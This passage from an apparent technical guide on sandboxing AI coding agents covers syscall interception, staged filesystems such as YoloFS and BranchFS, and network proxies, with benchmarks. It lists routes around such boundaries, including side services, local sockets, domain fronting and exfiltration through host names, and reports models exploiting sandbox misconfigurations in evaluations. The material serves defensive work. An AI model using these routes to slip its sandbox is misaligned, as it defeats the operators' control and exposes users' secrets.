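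Janus's kernel module prevented arguments from changing after the check by first copying them into kernel memory and making the kernel use that copy. This took about a quarter of the module's code. Janus still couldn't support multithreaded programs, which would rule out much of the software that agents run today.

User notification reintroduces the earlier race condition. The Linux man-pages warn that the mechanism "must not be used to make security policy decisions" about a system call, because a supervisor that lets the call continue can't guarantee what the kernel will execute. MIT's *Lecture 7* (2025), from an operating systems course, notes that Linux, Windows and macOS have since added sandboxing to the kernel, partly to avoid the problems Garfinkel found.

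### How Sandlock avoids the race

*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) combines user notification with Landlock, one of these kernel features. Landlock lets a process without administrator rights restrict its own access to files and network ports, and that of every process it starts. The kernel applies the rules to the file it is about to open, so changing the text of a path after a check doesn't bypass them. Zhong and colleagues note the disadvantage that a running process can add restrictions but can't remove them. If the agent turns out to need another directory, the operator has to restart the agent.

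Sandlock uses Landlock or a fixed seccomp filter to enforce every rule it can settle before the program starts. The supervisor handles only decisions that depend on events during the run, such as whether the program may contact a particular address. For a network connection, the supervisor copies the address once, checks the copy, obtains a duplicate of the program's socket and makes the connection itself. The original call never continues, so a later change to the address has no effect.

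Sandlock can't make the `execve` call, which starts a new program, on the agent's behalf, because `execve` replaces the contents of the process that makes it. The kernel has to continue the agent's original call and will read the arguments from memory again. Sandlock therefore freezes every thread and process that could write to that memory before it reads the arguments. It also traces the creation of new processes so that none can appear unnoticed during the check. If the system's settings prevent this, Sandlock refuses the call.

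Even if the supervisor can read the arguments reliably, a rule against `curl` is as easy to get around as a harness's command filter. Wang and Zheng say that such rules aren't a boundary, and suggest using the information as a signal. For example, when a test runner starts, the supervisor can withdraw the network access that the installation step needed.

On an ordinary laptop-class processor, Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to the start of a command, and running `echo` was about 44 times faster than in Docker. The database server Redis handled 75,200 write requests per second inside Sandlock and 75,500 outside it, a difference within measurement noise. But that benchmark used the default fixed rules, under which most operations never reach the supervisor. When the supervisor handled each message, the median time for a small network exchange rose from 20 to 55 microseconds. That increase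 is negligible next to a call to a language model, which takes at least a tenth of a second. Creating a process took about half a millisecond, so a build that starts 10,000 processes would spend roughly five seconds creating them. Wang and Zheng give no timings for a large build.

Their security evidence is more limited. Sandlock passed all ten allow-or-deny checks they report, but none of these checks includes an attempt to win the race that the design addresses. They recommend a small virtual machine for hostile code on shared servers, because Sandlock offers no protection against flaws in the kernel.

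### What the boundary doesn't cover

A boundary around the agent's processes applies to those processes and their children. The agent may still be able to ask something else to act for it. An operator should go through at least the following before relying on the boundary:

- Background services that run outside the boundary, such as job schedulers and container managers, act with their own permissions. If the agent can send one of them a request, the resulting file access or connection won't pass through the interceptor. Garfinkel calls these "unhelpful processes". The operator should remove the agent's access to any service it doesn't need.
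- Tool servers need the same attention. An MCP server that the developer started separately isn't a child of the agent, and one on another company's machine is out of reach altogether. Local servers can run inside the boundary or in one of their own. Microsoft found that a server could also quietly expand what its tools do after the operator had approved it.
- Some model providers offer web search or code execution on their own machines. The agent's computer then sends only a request to the model, and the provider's computer contacts the website. A local firewall can't block this, so the operator has to turn these tools off in the account or request settings, or have a proxy reject requests that enable them.
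- Local sockets let programs on one machine exchange data without using the network. They can also pass open files to each other, so a process that can read secrets could hand one to a process that has internet access. Landlock can block one kind of socket, which has no file name, while others appear as files and need separate rules. AgentBouncer permits loopback connections on the grounds that they never leave the development environment. That is reasonable in a container with its own network, but on a developer's laptop a service that listens on loopback might forward the data.
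- The connection to the model has to stay open, and everything the agent reads may travel over it. Many customers share the provider's address, so a rule that permits the address doesn't ensure that data goes to the operator's own account. Keeping the API key outside the boundary and letting a proxy attach it helps, provided that the proxy also rejects any other key.

The agent's output is also a route to control. Joos and Pradel mention code that does nothing harmful until an automated build runs it after the agent has finished. The code then runs outside the boundary, on a build server that may have more access than the agent did.

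### Testing the boundary and failing closed

Wang and Zheng's ten checks are a good pattern for a coverage test because most of them come in pairs. A read should fail outside the permitted directories and succeed inside them, and a connection should fail if the host is unlisted and succeed if it is listed. If each pair tested only for failure, a sandbox in which nothing works would pass.

To test file access, the operator can create two marker files, each containing a unique random string, with one in a place the agent should be able to reach and the other in a place it shouldn't. The operator then tries to read both files by every available route: the harness's own file tool, a shell command, a script that runs during a build, each tool server, and a background process that outlives the command that started it. If a route returns the contents of either file and the interceptor's log has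 no entry for the read, the interceptor doesn't cover that route, even if the agent was allowed to read the file.

A marker domain does the same job for the network. The operator registers a domain that isn't on the list of permitted hosts and logs every request that reaches its web server and name server. The test should include a program that follows the proxy setting and one that ignores it, connections over both IPv4 and IPv6, and a simple name lookup, since the name itself can carry data. The server logs are better evidence than an error message on the agent's machine, because a request can arrive even if the reply gets lost.

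The operator should then stop the interceptor and repeat the tests. With the proxy off, no request should reach an outside host, even a permitted one. Any request that succeeds has taken another route. The operator should also interrupt the start-up script halfway, which would expose the weakness in Winninger's container session described above.

These tests cover only routes that someone has thought of. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks the company's testing partners to have the model look for others. The model first studies the sandbox's configuration and then tries to escape, under close human supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. It has instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. Anthropic also wants partners to verify the configuration before every evaluation and to allow no outside connection by default except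 to the model. A search of the company's internal evaluations had found several sandbox misconfigurations that models used, although none led to a break-in elsewhere.

A system that keeps changing needs repeated testing. Microsoft recently closed a gap where an action blocked through one tool was still possible through another execution channel. For every control, its reviewers now ask whether the same effect can be achieved by a different path.

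An interceptor should also fail closed, so that an operation doesn't go ahead if the interceptor crashes or can't reach a decision. Sandlock won't start on a kernel older than Linux 6.12, because it would have to enforce a weaker policy there. With user notification, if the supervisor dies, the kernel returns an error for the calls waiting for it. Failing closed does interrupt work. Zhong and colleagues collected sandbox reports showing that users switch the protection off when it interrupts them too often, so the error should tell the operator which rule to change.

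Refusing a single system call can be unsafe. Some programs start with full privileges and use `setuid` to give them up. Garfinkel found that several common ones never check whether this call succeeded, so if a sandbox refuses it, they keep running with full privileges. Garfinkel advises either allowing calls that reduce a program's privileges or stopping the program entirely.

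## Intercepting file access

Once a mount namespace has made the operator's filesystem the agent's root directory, the operator's software handles every path the agent can name. On Linux, this software can run either inside the kernel or as an ordinary program that uses an interface called FUSE. An ordinary program is easier to write and does less damage when it crashes, but every operation has to pass from the kernel to the program and back.

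### One write through FUSE

FUSE (Filesystem in Userspace) lets an ordinary program, called the daemon, answer file operations for a directory. The Linux kernel documentation's *FUSE* lists the steps in deleting a file, and a write normally goes through the same steps. Suppose the daemon serves `/work` and keeps the real files in `/srv/real`, and the agent runs a shell command that adds a line to `/work/README.md`.

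1. The daemon asks for work by reading from the special file `/dev/fuse`. If there is none, it sleeps.
2. The shell command calls `write`. The kernel recognises that the file belongs to a FUSE directory and passes the call to its FUSE module.
3. The module turns the call into a request, adds it to a queue and wakes the daemon. The shell command goes to sleep.
4. The kernel copies the request into the daemon's memory and moves it to a list of requests in progress.
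5. The daemon decides what to do. It can write the line to `/srv/real/README.md`, write it to a private copy, or refuse.
6. The daemon writes its reply to `/dev/fuse`. The kernel finds the matching request, copies the result and wakes the shell command, whose `write` call returns.

FUSE also has a write-back mode, in which the kernel collects new data in memory and sends it to the daemon later. In this mode `write` can return before the daemon has received anything, so an interceptor has to make its decision when the program opens the file.

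The daemon can delay an operation by withholding its reply. The kernel documentation warns that a user could stall other people's programs this way by getting them to access a FUSE directory, so by default only the user who mounted the directory can access it. An operator who runs the agent and the daemon under separate accounts needs the `allow_other` option, which only root can normally set. Running both under one account is simpler but loses the protection that separation provides. FUSE leaves ordinary permission checks to the daemon unless the operator adds `default_permissions`.

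A FUSE directory can hang if the daemon tries to use a file that it serves itself, because it may end up waiting for its own reply. Killing the daemon doesn't always end the hang, but the kernel provides an `abort` file for each mount. When the operator writes anything to that file, all waiting and new requests return errors, so the interceptor fails closed. A smaller problem arises if the user presses Ctrl-C while the daemon is waiting for someone to approve an access. The kernel notifies the daemon, which may ignore the notice, but a well-made interceptor would withdraw the approval request.

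### FUSE, OverlayFS or a kernel filesystem

*Fork, Explore, Commit* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) presents BranchFS, a FUSE filesystem that gives an agent a "branch", which at first looks identical to the original directory. When the agent first modifies a file, BranchFS copies the whole file into separate storage and uses the copy from then on. Creating a branch takes about 0.3 milliseconds, whether the directory holds 100 files or 10,000.

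BranchFS is mainly for agents that try several solutions at once. An agent might attempt three bug fixes in three branches and commit the first one that passes the tests, which invalidates the other two. BranchFS is less suitable for an operator who wants to review changes before they take effect, because a program can commit a branch by using a control file inside the filesystem. The operator would have to keep the agent away from that file. Wang and Zheng also note that a symbolic link to an absolute path outside the branch leads to the real file. The agent can change that file through the link unless something else blocks the path.

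OverlayFS, which is part of Linux, places a writable layer over a read-only one. When a program changes a file from the lower layer, OverlayFS copies the file to the upper layer. When a program deletes one, OverlayFS leaves a marker that hides it. This keeps an agent's changes separate from the original files, and several agent sandboxes use OverlayFS for this purpose. But renaming a file also copies it, so renaming a 10 GB dataset means copying 10 GB. OverlayFS also cannot pause an access while a person or another program decides whether to allow it.

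Another option is a stackable kernel filesystem, such as YoloFS from Zhong and colleagues, which sits on top of an existing filesystem such as Ext4 and uses it for storage. Like a FUSE daemon, YoloFS can pause an access, but it doesn't have to send every operation out of the kernel. However, an error in kernel code can crash the whole machine.

| | FUSE, as in BranchFS | OverlayFS | Kernel filesystem, as in YoloFS |
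|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | 3,400 lines of Rust | Nothing to write for basic staging, but snapshots and review need extra software | 2,700 lines of C in the kernel and 8,000 lines of Rust outside it |
| Privileges | None for an ordinary mount, but administrator rights for some faster modes | Usually root | Root to load the kernel module |
| Throughput when reading data already in memory | 62% to 93% below Ext4 | 19% to 23% below Ext4 | Same as Ext4 |
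| Can pause an access for a decision | Yes | No | Yes |

Zhong and colleagues measured these speeds in their tests of the three systems. The speeds depend heavily on how BranchFS uses FUSE, as the measurements below show.

### How YoloFS stages changes

OverlayFS has to copy renamed files because it stores changes in a directory tree that mirrors the original one. YoloFS separates file contents from file names. It puts new and changed contents in the flat file store, a single directory of numbered files. An override tree in the kernel's memory records whether each changed path leads to a numbered file in the store, a place in the original filesystem, or nothing, if the agent has deleted it. Any path without an entry leads to the original file.

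YoloFS also appends each change in the override tree to a session journal on disk. A separate command-line program, `yolo`, replays this journal to show the user what changed, commit the changes, or rebuild the tree after a crash. The kernel doesn't need to read the journal.

Zhong and colleagues illustrate this with six system calls. The original directory `a` contains the files `x`, `y` and `z`.

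| Call | Change in the override tree | Journal record |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Open `a/x` and empty it | `a/x` leads to staged file 1, which is empty | Stage `a/x` as 1 |
| 2. Write to the open file | None, because the data goes straight into staged file 1 | None |
| 3. Delete `a/y` | `a/y` leads to nothing | Delete `a/y` |
| 4. Rename `a/x` to `a/y` | `a/y` leads to staged file 1 and `a/x` to nothing | Rename `a/x` to `a/y` |
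| 5. Create the directory `c` | `c` leads to staged item 2, an empty directory | Stage `c` as 2 |
| 6. Rename `a` to `c/b` | `c/b` leads to the original `a`, and `a` to nothing | Rename `a` to `c/b` |

The entries for `x` and `y` move with their directory in the last step. The agent now sees two files in `c/b`: `y`, with the new data, and `z`, still read from the original disk. That disk has not changed, and its `a` still contains all three files. If the user asks for a review, `yolo` compares the final tree with the disk and reports that `a` is now `c/b`, that `x` is gone and that `y` has new contents.

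None of the six calls copied an existing file, but only because the first call emptied `x`. If a program opens an original file for writing without emptying it, YoloFS copies the whole file into the store, so the first edit to a very large file will be slow even if the edit is small.

The user can then commit the changes, discard them or leave them for later. To commit, `yolo` works through the final tree, moving files into place and deleting any file whose path no longer leads to anything. If the agent has swapped two files' names, `yolo` first moves the files to temporary names so that neither overwrites the other. The agent can't commit or discard its own work, because the kernel rejects these requests from any process whose root filesystem is YoloFS.

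Zhong and colleagues leave conflicts between sessions to other tools. If the user edits a file while the agent's version is waiting for review, committing the agent's version would presumably overwrite the user's edit. Comparing the two versions first would be wise.

### A snapshot after every command

By default, `yolo` takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent which files that command created, changed or deleted. Without snapshots, the user would see only the combined result of the whole session and could undo one bad command only by discarding all the session's changes.

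With OverlayFS, an operator can get a similar result by freezing the writable layer and putting a new one on top. But each snapshot adds another layer that OverlayFS must search to find an untouched file. In Zhong and colleagues' tests, OverlayFS failed at about 50 snapshots because the list of layers became too long for the kernel to accept.

YoloFS takes a snapshot by adding a marker to the journal and increasing a counter. When a program next opens an older staged file for writing, YoloFS makes a new copy and keeps the old one for the snapshot. The kernel uses a single override tree, so ordinary operations don't slow down as snapshots accumulate. Each journal record also includes what the path pointed to before the change, so `yolo` can list the effects of one command by reading only the records between two markers.

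An agent can return to an earlier snapshot, which Zhong and colleagues call travel. `yolo` replays the relevant parts of the journal to build the old tree, then installs it in the kernel. Travel adds another marker and deletes nothing. Suppose an agent runs command A, takes a snapshot, runs command B, returns to the snapshot and runs command C. If it then decides that B was right, it can go back to the state just before the first return. The files now reflect A and B, while C's changes remain in the journal as an abandoned branch. By contrast, a rollback in ZFS, a filesystem with built-in snapshots, discards everything after the restored snapshot, including any evidence of what went wrong.

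### Rules for paths, and the SSH key

Staging protects files from bad writes but does nothing about reads. YoloFS therefore lets the user assign a rule to any path:

| Rule | Reading and running files | Changing files |
|---|---|---|
| `allow` | Permits | Permits |
| `write-ask` | Permits | Asks the user |
| `read-only` | Permits | Refuses |
| `ask` | Asks the user | Asks the user |
| `deny` | Refuses | Refuses |

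A rule applies to everything below its path unless a more specific rule overrides it. A user might set `ask` for the home directory, `allow` for the project and `deny` for `~/.ssh`. The system's ordinary file permissions still apply, so `allow` can't give the agent access that the user doesn't have.

When an access needs the user's decision, the kernel puts the thread that requested it to sleep and sends `yolo` the path, the operation and the process name. The thread resumes when the user answers. If nobody answers in time, YoloFS refuses the access. The user can also turn the answer into a rule, which applies from the next access and doesn't require restarting the agent.

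In the running example, the build command can run without approval. When the malicious dependency's build script tries to open `~/.ssh/id_rsa`, the default rule for the home directory is `ask`, so the script pauses and the user sees a request to read the key. This request is much easier to judge than a request to run `cargo build`. The user refuses, and the script gets an error.

If the script also modifies the user's shell configuration, and the user has allowed writes there, YoloFS stages the change. When the command ends, `yolo` shows the agent the refused read and the staged change. In Zhong and colleagues' example, which illustrates the design and isn't a test result, the agent recognises the attack, returns to the previous snapshot and tries a different dependency. The key is protected whether or not the agent notices the attack.

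Whether YoloFS prompts the user depends on their earlier answers. Its rules apply to paths, whichever program makes the access. If the user permanently allowed reads of the SSH key so that `git push` could log in to a server, a build script could later read the key without a prompt. Answering each request separately is safer for secrets, even though it means more prompts.

### Eleven harmful commands and 112 routine tasks

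To test whether agents would notice hidden damage, Zhong and colleagues wrote 11 small projects in which an ordinary command did something destructive. For example, a code formatter deleted documentation, and a packaging command deleted the source code. The cause was in a readable script in some projects, and several scripts deep or inside a compiled program in others. They ran Claude Code with and without YoloFS, along with three other harnesses, on models from early 2026 or before.

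Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 tasks. In the other, it decompiled the program and asked the user before running it. Copilot also caught one, and Gemini caught none, although it failed to run the command in two. Codex asked for permission every time because its sandbox had blocked the command, but its request didn't indicate that the command had hidden effects.

With YoloFS, the original files survived all 11 tasks. In eight of them, Claude Code recognised from the list of changes that something was wrong and restored the previous snapshot, without being told to look for damage. For example, when a linter, which should only check code, deleted two files, Claude Code flagged the deletions as unusual and undid them.

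In the other three tasks, the model accepted the damage. A deployment script had copied the source code to a new directory and deleted the original, and the model took this for normal deployment. An installer and a configuration fixer had overwritten settings files with plausible values. YoloFS kept these changes staged, so a user could still have rejected them, but the experiment didn't test whether real users would.

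The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code. Zhong and colleagues chose this size to make the changes easy for an agent to spot. In a real project, two deleted files may be hard to find among thousands that a build has legitimately changed. Their performance test, which built the Linux kernel, ended with a commit of more than 100,000 files, too many for anyone to review one by one.

Their other experiment measured how often the user has to step in. Each of its 112 tasks required one file operation, such as copying or deleting a file, inside the project, outside it or through a symbolic link. A test program approved every request and chose "don't ask again" whenever that option was available.

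| Harness | Tasks completed | User interactions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini | 75% | 2.2 |

YoloFS more than halved the number of times Claude Code interrupted the user. Most of the reduction came from work inside the project, where interruptions fell from 0.8 per task to none. For files outside the project, they fell only from 1.1 to 0.9. Codex interrupted the user as rarely as YoloFS did, but it needed 1.8 tool calls per task instead of 1.1 because it often tried a command in its sandbox, failed, and ran it again outside.

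For a fair comparison, the researchers told the agents to use shell commands in these tasks. The results therefore provide little evidence about a harness's built-in file tools, which would presumably write to the real disk unless the whole harness runs inside the YoloFS mount.

### The cost of leaving the kernel

Zhong and colleagues compared the speed of YoloFS, OverlayFS and BranchFS on a server with Linux 6.8. They read and wrote a 1 GB file, already in the staging area, 4 KB at a time. YoloFS stayed within 2% of plain Ext4. BranchFS lost about 85% of the throughput for writes. For reads of data already in memory, it lost 62% when they were sequential and 93% when they were random. When the data had to come from the disk, those losses fell to 3% and 17%, because the disk was slow enough to hide most of the overhead.

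Operations on names and directories, such as renaming or listing files, took more than 20 times as long in BranchFS as in the other filesystems. Building the Linux kernel took about 20 seconds on Ext4, and BranchFS added more than two minutes. The slow name and directory operations probably explain much of this delay, because a build opens and looks up many small files. A bug then stopped BranchFS from continuing the test. Over the whole development session, YoloFS took as long as Ext4, apart from an extra 3.5 seconds for the final commit, and OverlayFS was 18% slower than YoloFS.

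Wang and Zheng consider BranchFS fast enough because an agent spends most of its time waiting for the model. This is convincing for an agent that edits a few source files between calls, but not for a build that takes at least seven times as long.

These results come from one research prototype, however, and part of the cost is due to its design. In Wang and Zheng's own tests, on Linux 6.17, they read a 50 MB file in blocks of 64 KB:

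| Method | Read throughput |
|---|---|
| Directly from the native filesystem | 8,800 MB/s |
| BranchFS with ordinary FUSE | 1,655 MB/s |
| BranchFS with FUSE passthrough | 7,236 MB/s |

With ordinary FUSE, BranchFS lost 81% of the native speed, which is in line with Zhong and colleagues' results. With passthrough it lost only 18%. (BranchFS also beat the native filesystem at writing, but only because it ignores requests to force data onto the disk until the agent commits.)

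According to the Linux kernel documentation's *FUSE Passthrough*, the daemon registers a real file with the kernel and gets an identifier for it. When a program opens the corresponding FUSE file, the daemon includes this identifier in its reply, and the kernel then reads and writes the real file directly. The daemon can still pause or refuse the open, but it no longer receives the individual reads and writes, so it can't record how much of the file the program read or stop the program partway through.

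FUSE passthrough wasn't available to Zhong and colleagues. The patches were still under review in February 2024, too late for Linux 6.8 (Goldstein, 2024, *FUSE passthrough for file io*). Passthrough wouldn't have changed their read and write figures, because BranchFS uses it only for unmodified files and they tested a staged one. The kernel also supports passthrough for writing, so another FUSE filesystem could use it for staged copies.

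Passthrough would help much less with a build, because the daemon still has to answer every lookup and every request to open a file. It also requires `CAP_SYS_ADMIN`, a broad administrative privilege, partly because the daemon could otherwise make the kernel hold open an unlimited number of files that don't count against the daemon's limit. An operator who chose FUSE to avoid running anything as root loses that benefit.

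A newer feature, FUSE over io_uring, speeds up the exchange between the kernel and the daemon. io_uring is a Linux interface in which a program and the kernel share queues of requests and results. According to the Linux kernel's *FUSE-over-io-uring design documentation*, each processor core gets its own queue, and the daemon can return one result and fetch the next request in a single step. A further option, zero-copy, lets the daemon work directly on the memory of the program that made the request, but it also needs `CAP_SYS_ADMIN`. Linus Torvalds merged zero-copy for Linux 7.3 in August 2026, according to the kernel's *History log of /linux/Documentation/filesystems/fuse/uapi/fuse-uapi-io-uring.rst*.

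Koong, the kernel developer behind zero-copy, measured its effect with 1 MB requests. Random read throughput rose from about 2,100 to 2,600 MB/s when reads bypassed the kernel's file cache, and from about 1,900 to 2,400 MB/s when they used it. Write throughput improved by about 10% through the cache and didn't change when writes bypassed it. LWN's *Improving FUSE writeback performance* reports that Koong had earlier gained around 45% in write throughput by removing an extra copy that FUSE made before sending data to the daemon.

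These gains apply mostly to large transfers, and none of these tests measures a build with thousands of small files. An operator whose agent mainly edits text can probably use FUSE without noticing a slowdown. Before adopting FUSE, an operator whose agent compiles large projects should time a typical build on a current kernel, with and without the FUSE directory.

### What restoring files can't undo

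A restored file may no longer match what a running program has in memory. Suppose an agent edits a settings file and loads it into a running Python session. If the agent then restores the old file, the session still uses the new settings. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) points out that restoring only the process is just as bad, because the process may rely on files that have since changed. A common remedy is to restart the process and repeat every earlier action, which took about 14 seconds on average in the paper's tests.

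DeltaBox saves files and memory together. For files, it uses DeltaFS, a modified OverlayFS. Standard OverlayFS fixes its layers when mounted, and remounting it while programs have files open fails or causes trouble. DeltaFS can switch layers while programs run. For memory, DeltaBox uses the system call `fork` between actions to make a frozen copy of the agent's process. The copy and the original share each memory page until one of them changes it. Saving takes 10.83 milliseconds and happens while the agent waits for the model. Restoring takes 1.86 milliseconds on average, or 9.29 if DeltaBox has already discarded the frozen copy and must use a saved image. E2B, a sandbox service that restores a whole virtual machine, took 425 milliseconds in the same tests.

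DeltaFS and YoloFS differ in how they handle files that stay open during a snapshot. DeltaFS checks at each access whether the layers have changed since the program opened the file. If they have, it redirects writes to the new layer. YoloFS makes its new copy only when a program opens the file. Judging by its published description, a server that keeps its log file open would continue writing to the old version and alter the snapshot. Zhong and colleagues don't report a test of this case.

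DeltaBox covers fewer files than YoloFS, because it restores only the task's code repository and shares all other files between attempts. It also requires more integration with the agent. The connection to the model has to run in a separate process, because `fork` can't safely copy a live connection and the threads that manage it. The adapter for Codex is about 2,200 lines long.

The two systems also have different aims. DeltaBox returns a process to the exact instruction after the snapshot, with no memory of what happened later. This suits a search program that tries many solutions and keeps track of them elsewhere. YoloFS leaves the agent's memory alone, so the agent can avoid the malicious dependency on its next attempt.

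A much simpler design is to copy the whole workspace before each risky command. Yan (2025), in *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents*, did this with a 250 MB project and restored the copy if the command failed. The system blocked or rolled back every harmful command in its tests. Yan gives the overhead as 14.5%, but this doesn't match the paper's timings. Installing a Python package took 4.69 seconds without the sandbox and 6.51 seconds with it, a 39% increase.

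The more serious weakness is that the system restores the backup only if a command returns an error code. A malicious `cargo build` could steal a key, compile the project correctly and return no error, so the sandbox would delete its backup and keep the changes. The sandbox also chooses which commands need a backup by looking at their text, and relying on command text has often caused harness filters to fail.

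No filesystem can reverse an effect on another computer. Yan notes that restoring files doesn't "un-send" a web request, and suggests that a sandbox should have an opposite action for each request it allows. If an agent has started a cloud server, for example, the sandbox would shut it down. Dong and colleagues repeat harmless requests, such as package downloads, after a restore. For something like a database write, they say the remote service has to cooperate.

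Some effects cannot be undone. Once a program has read a secret, restoring the file does not help, because the program still has the contents in memory. To protect the secret, either a file interceptor must block the read or a network interceptor must stop the program from sending the data out. If the build script has already sent the SSH key to someone else, the user's only real remedy is to remove the key from every server that accepts it and create a new one.

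## Intercepting network traffic

Once the build script has the SSH key in memory, the operator's last chance to stop the theft is on the network. An interceptor there is usually a proxy, a program that receives the agent's requests and passes them on to the real servers. The operator has to decide separately how traffic reaches the proxy and how much of each request the proxy can read. Nearly all web traffic is encrypted, so a proxy can receive every packet and still be unable to read the contents.

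### Explicit proxies, transparent proxies and VPNs

The simplest method is an explicit proxy, which the agent's programs are configured to contact themselves. Many programs read its address from the environment variables `HTTP_PROXY` and `HTTPS_PROXY`. According to Anthropic's guide to deploying Claude Code securely, these programs include `curl`, `pip`, `npm` and `git`. The `fetch()` function in Node.js ignores the variables unless the operator uses version 24 or later and sets `NODE_USE_ENV_PROXY=1`. A program that ignores the variables connects directly, or fails if a firewall blocks direct connections.

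With an explicit proxy, the program sends the proxy a hostname, and the proxy looks up the address. The operator can therefore block the agent's own name lookups, which could otherwise carry data out. An example from CNCF, the foundation behind Kubernetes, sends an OpenClaw agent's traffic through one NGINX server and uses firewall rules to drop any traffic that doesn't go through it. NGINX writes a trace record for every request and blocks every site except nginx.org and duckduckgo.com.

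A transparent proxy doesn't need the program's cooperation. When the program tries to connect to the real server, a firewall rule redirects the connection to the proxy. mitmproxy, a widely used open-source proxy, then gets the original destination from the firewall. Redirection catches programs that ignore the environment variables, but it misses traffic the rule doesn't cover, such as UDP if the rule redirects only TCP. A transparent proxy is also easy to set up incorrectly. mitmproxy's *Proxy Modes* warns that if a router rewrites the destination address too early, the proxy can't recover it. The proxy machine may also automatically send the client a shorter route to the internet, which the client then uses to bypass the proxy.

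On Linux, mitmproxy can also use eBPF to capture traffic from programs on the same machine. The operator can limit the capture to one program name, but this filter is a debugging aid and offers no security, since a script can avoid capture by copying `curl` to a file with another name.

The third method is to capture packets through a VPN or a virtual network interface. *A more user-friendly transparent mode, based on WireGuard* (Valentini, 2022) introduced mitmproxy's VPN mode, mainly for phones and other separate devices. In this mode, any standard WireGuard client can send the machine's packets to a VPN server inside mitmproxy. Another mitmproxy mode creates a virtual network card and intercepts whatever Linux routes to it. Both modes can capture UDP as well as TCP.

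However, a VPN captures only traffic to the addresses that the client routes into it. The configuration file that mitmproxy generates covers all IPv4 addresses but no IPv6 addresses, because mitmproxy's IPv6 support is incomplete. On a machine with a working IPv6 connection, an agent could reach IPv6 servers without going through the VPN. An agent with administrator rights could also turn the VPN off.

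For most coding agents, an explicit proxy behind a strict firewall is probably the best choice, because a program that doesn't use the proxy can't reach the network. The other methods are worth the extra work if the agent depends on a program that can't use a proxy.

### What the interceptor can read

Suppose the build script sends the SSH key to `https://collector.example/upload`. The table shows what an interceptor could learn about this request at three depths.

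| Depth | Source of the information | The stolen-key request | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address and port | The `connect` call or the packet header | 203.0.113.20, port 443 | Which of the sites at that address the program wants |
| Host name | The request to the proxy, or the first message of the encrypted connection | `collector.example` | Whether the program is downloading or uploading, and to which account |
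| Method, URL, headers and body | The decrypted request | A POST to `/upload` with the key in the body | The meaning of data that the program encoded before sending |

If the operator permits only certain hosts, the host name is enough to stop this request. But the agent may need access to GitHub for its work, and the script could instead upload the key to an attacker's repository there. The interceptor needs at least the URL to detect that.

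A program can also give a misleading host name. In domain fronting, the connection's first message names a permitted site, while the encrypted request names another site at the same hosting company. Anthropic warns that its sandbox software is vulnerable to such techniques by default, because its proxy relies on the name the client supplies and doesn't decrypt the request. A proxy that decrypts traffic can compare the two names.

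Tests by Joos and Pradel suggest that a language model is much better at recognizing malicious connections when it sees the full URL and body of web requests. They compared their AgentBouncer, whose proxy gives the model both, with AgentSentinel, which provides neither. Both systems used GPT-5.6 Luna. In 100 network attacks, AgentSentinel's model judged the connection to the attacker safe 32 times, and AgentBouncer's did so twice. The missing URLs and bodies may not explain the whole gap, because the systems differ in other ways too and AgentSentinel sometimes judged an event against an outdated tool call.

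In one attack, which closely resembles the theft of the SSH key, a script read a configuration file, `/etc/security/group.conf`, and sent it in a POST request to `sync.telemetry-collect.net`. AgentBouncer's model allowed the read in three of the four versions of the attack, since reading the file does no harm in itself. It refused the POST in all four. One reason was that the request sent workspace content to an unrelated telemetry host.

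### One POST request through a decrypting proxy

When a program opens an encrypted connection, the server proves its identity with a certificate. The program accepts the certificate if a certificate authority it trusts has signed it. TLS interception adds the proxy to the list of trusted authorities. mitmproxy creates its own authority the first time it runs. The operator installs the authority's certificate in the agent's sandbox and keeps the private signing key outside.

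The build script's request then goes through these steps:

1. The script asks the proxy for a connection with `CONNECT collector.example:443`. An ordinary proxy would connect to the server and relay encrypted data that it can't read.
2. mitmproxy replies that the connection is ready, although it hasn't contacted the server yet.
3. The script starts the encrypted connection. Its first message contains the host name, so that a server with several sites can choose the right certificate. mitmproxy makes the script wait.
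4. mitmproxy connects to the real `collector.example` and reads its certificate.
5. mitmproxy creates a new certificate with the same host names, signs it with its own key and presents it to the script. The script accepts it because the sandbox trusts mitmproxy's authority.
6. The script sends its POST request. mitmproxy decrypts it and passes the method, URL and body to the operator's checking program.
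7. The checking program finds a private key in the body and refuses the request. The script receives an error, and the key never leaves the operator's machine.

If the checking program had allowed the request, mitmproxy would have encrypted it again and sent it over the connection from step 4.

In this sequence, mitmproxy contacts the attacker's server before anyone has checked the request. The attacker learns about the connection, and the host name can contain stolen data. For example, a script could split the key into pieces and connect to names under `collector.example`, each beginning with one piece. The operator should therefore check the host name in step 1, before the proxy looks it up. mitmproxy also has an option to skip reading the server's certificate in advance.

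The check in step 7 is also limited, because a search for private keys will find nothing in the request body if the script encrypts the key before sending it. The checking program would then have to refuse the request because of its destination, or because a build has no good reason to upload unreadable data.

### Holding a request until someone decides

The proxy can't recall a request after sending it, so it has to hold the whole request, including the body, until the check is complete. If it forwards a large upload while still receiving it, the first part may reach the attacker before the check ends. AgentSentinel has a similar problem because it reacts late. In Joos and Pradel's tests, 24 attacks took full effect even though AgentSentinel killed the process. Another 37 took partial effect, including uploads that reached the attacker with part of the body missing.

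The proxy should hold GET requests too. They are supposed to fetch data without changing anything, but a script can put the key in the URL.

While the proxy holds a request, the program that sent it may time out, and so may the tool call. AgentBouncer's model takes 3.3 seconds per decision, and tool calls in the tests had a limit of four minutes. A command that needed 70 decisions in a row would use up almost all of that time, but the average task without an attack needed 7.8 decisions in total. The remote server may also close the connection from step 4 during the wait, but this does no harm because the proxy can reconnect before it sends anything.

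A person may take far longer than a model to decide whether to approve a request. If the program times out and retries, the proxy may hold two copies of the request, and someone who approves both could place the same order twice. The proxy should discard a held request when the program disconnects. If a decision is likely to take minutes, the proxy may do better to refuse the request immediately, with an error message that explains why, and let the agent try again after approval. When the agent doesn't need the real answer, a stand-in reply like those in KAIROS avoids the wait.

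### Connections that a proxy can't decrypt

Some connections fail when a proxy tries to decrypt them, and the error message may not mention the proxy. The table lists the simpler cases, most of them from mitmproxy's *About Certificates* and *Protocols*.

| Cause | How it shows | What the operator can do |
|---|---|---|
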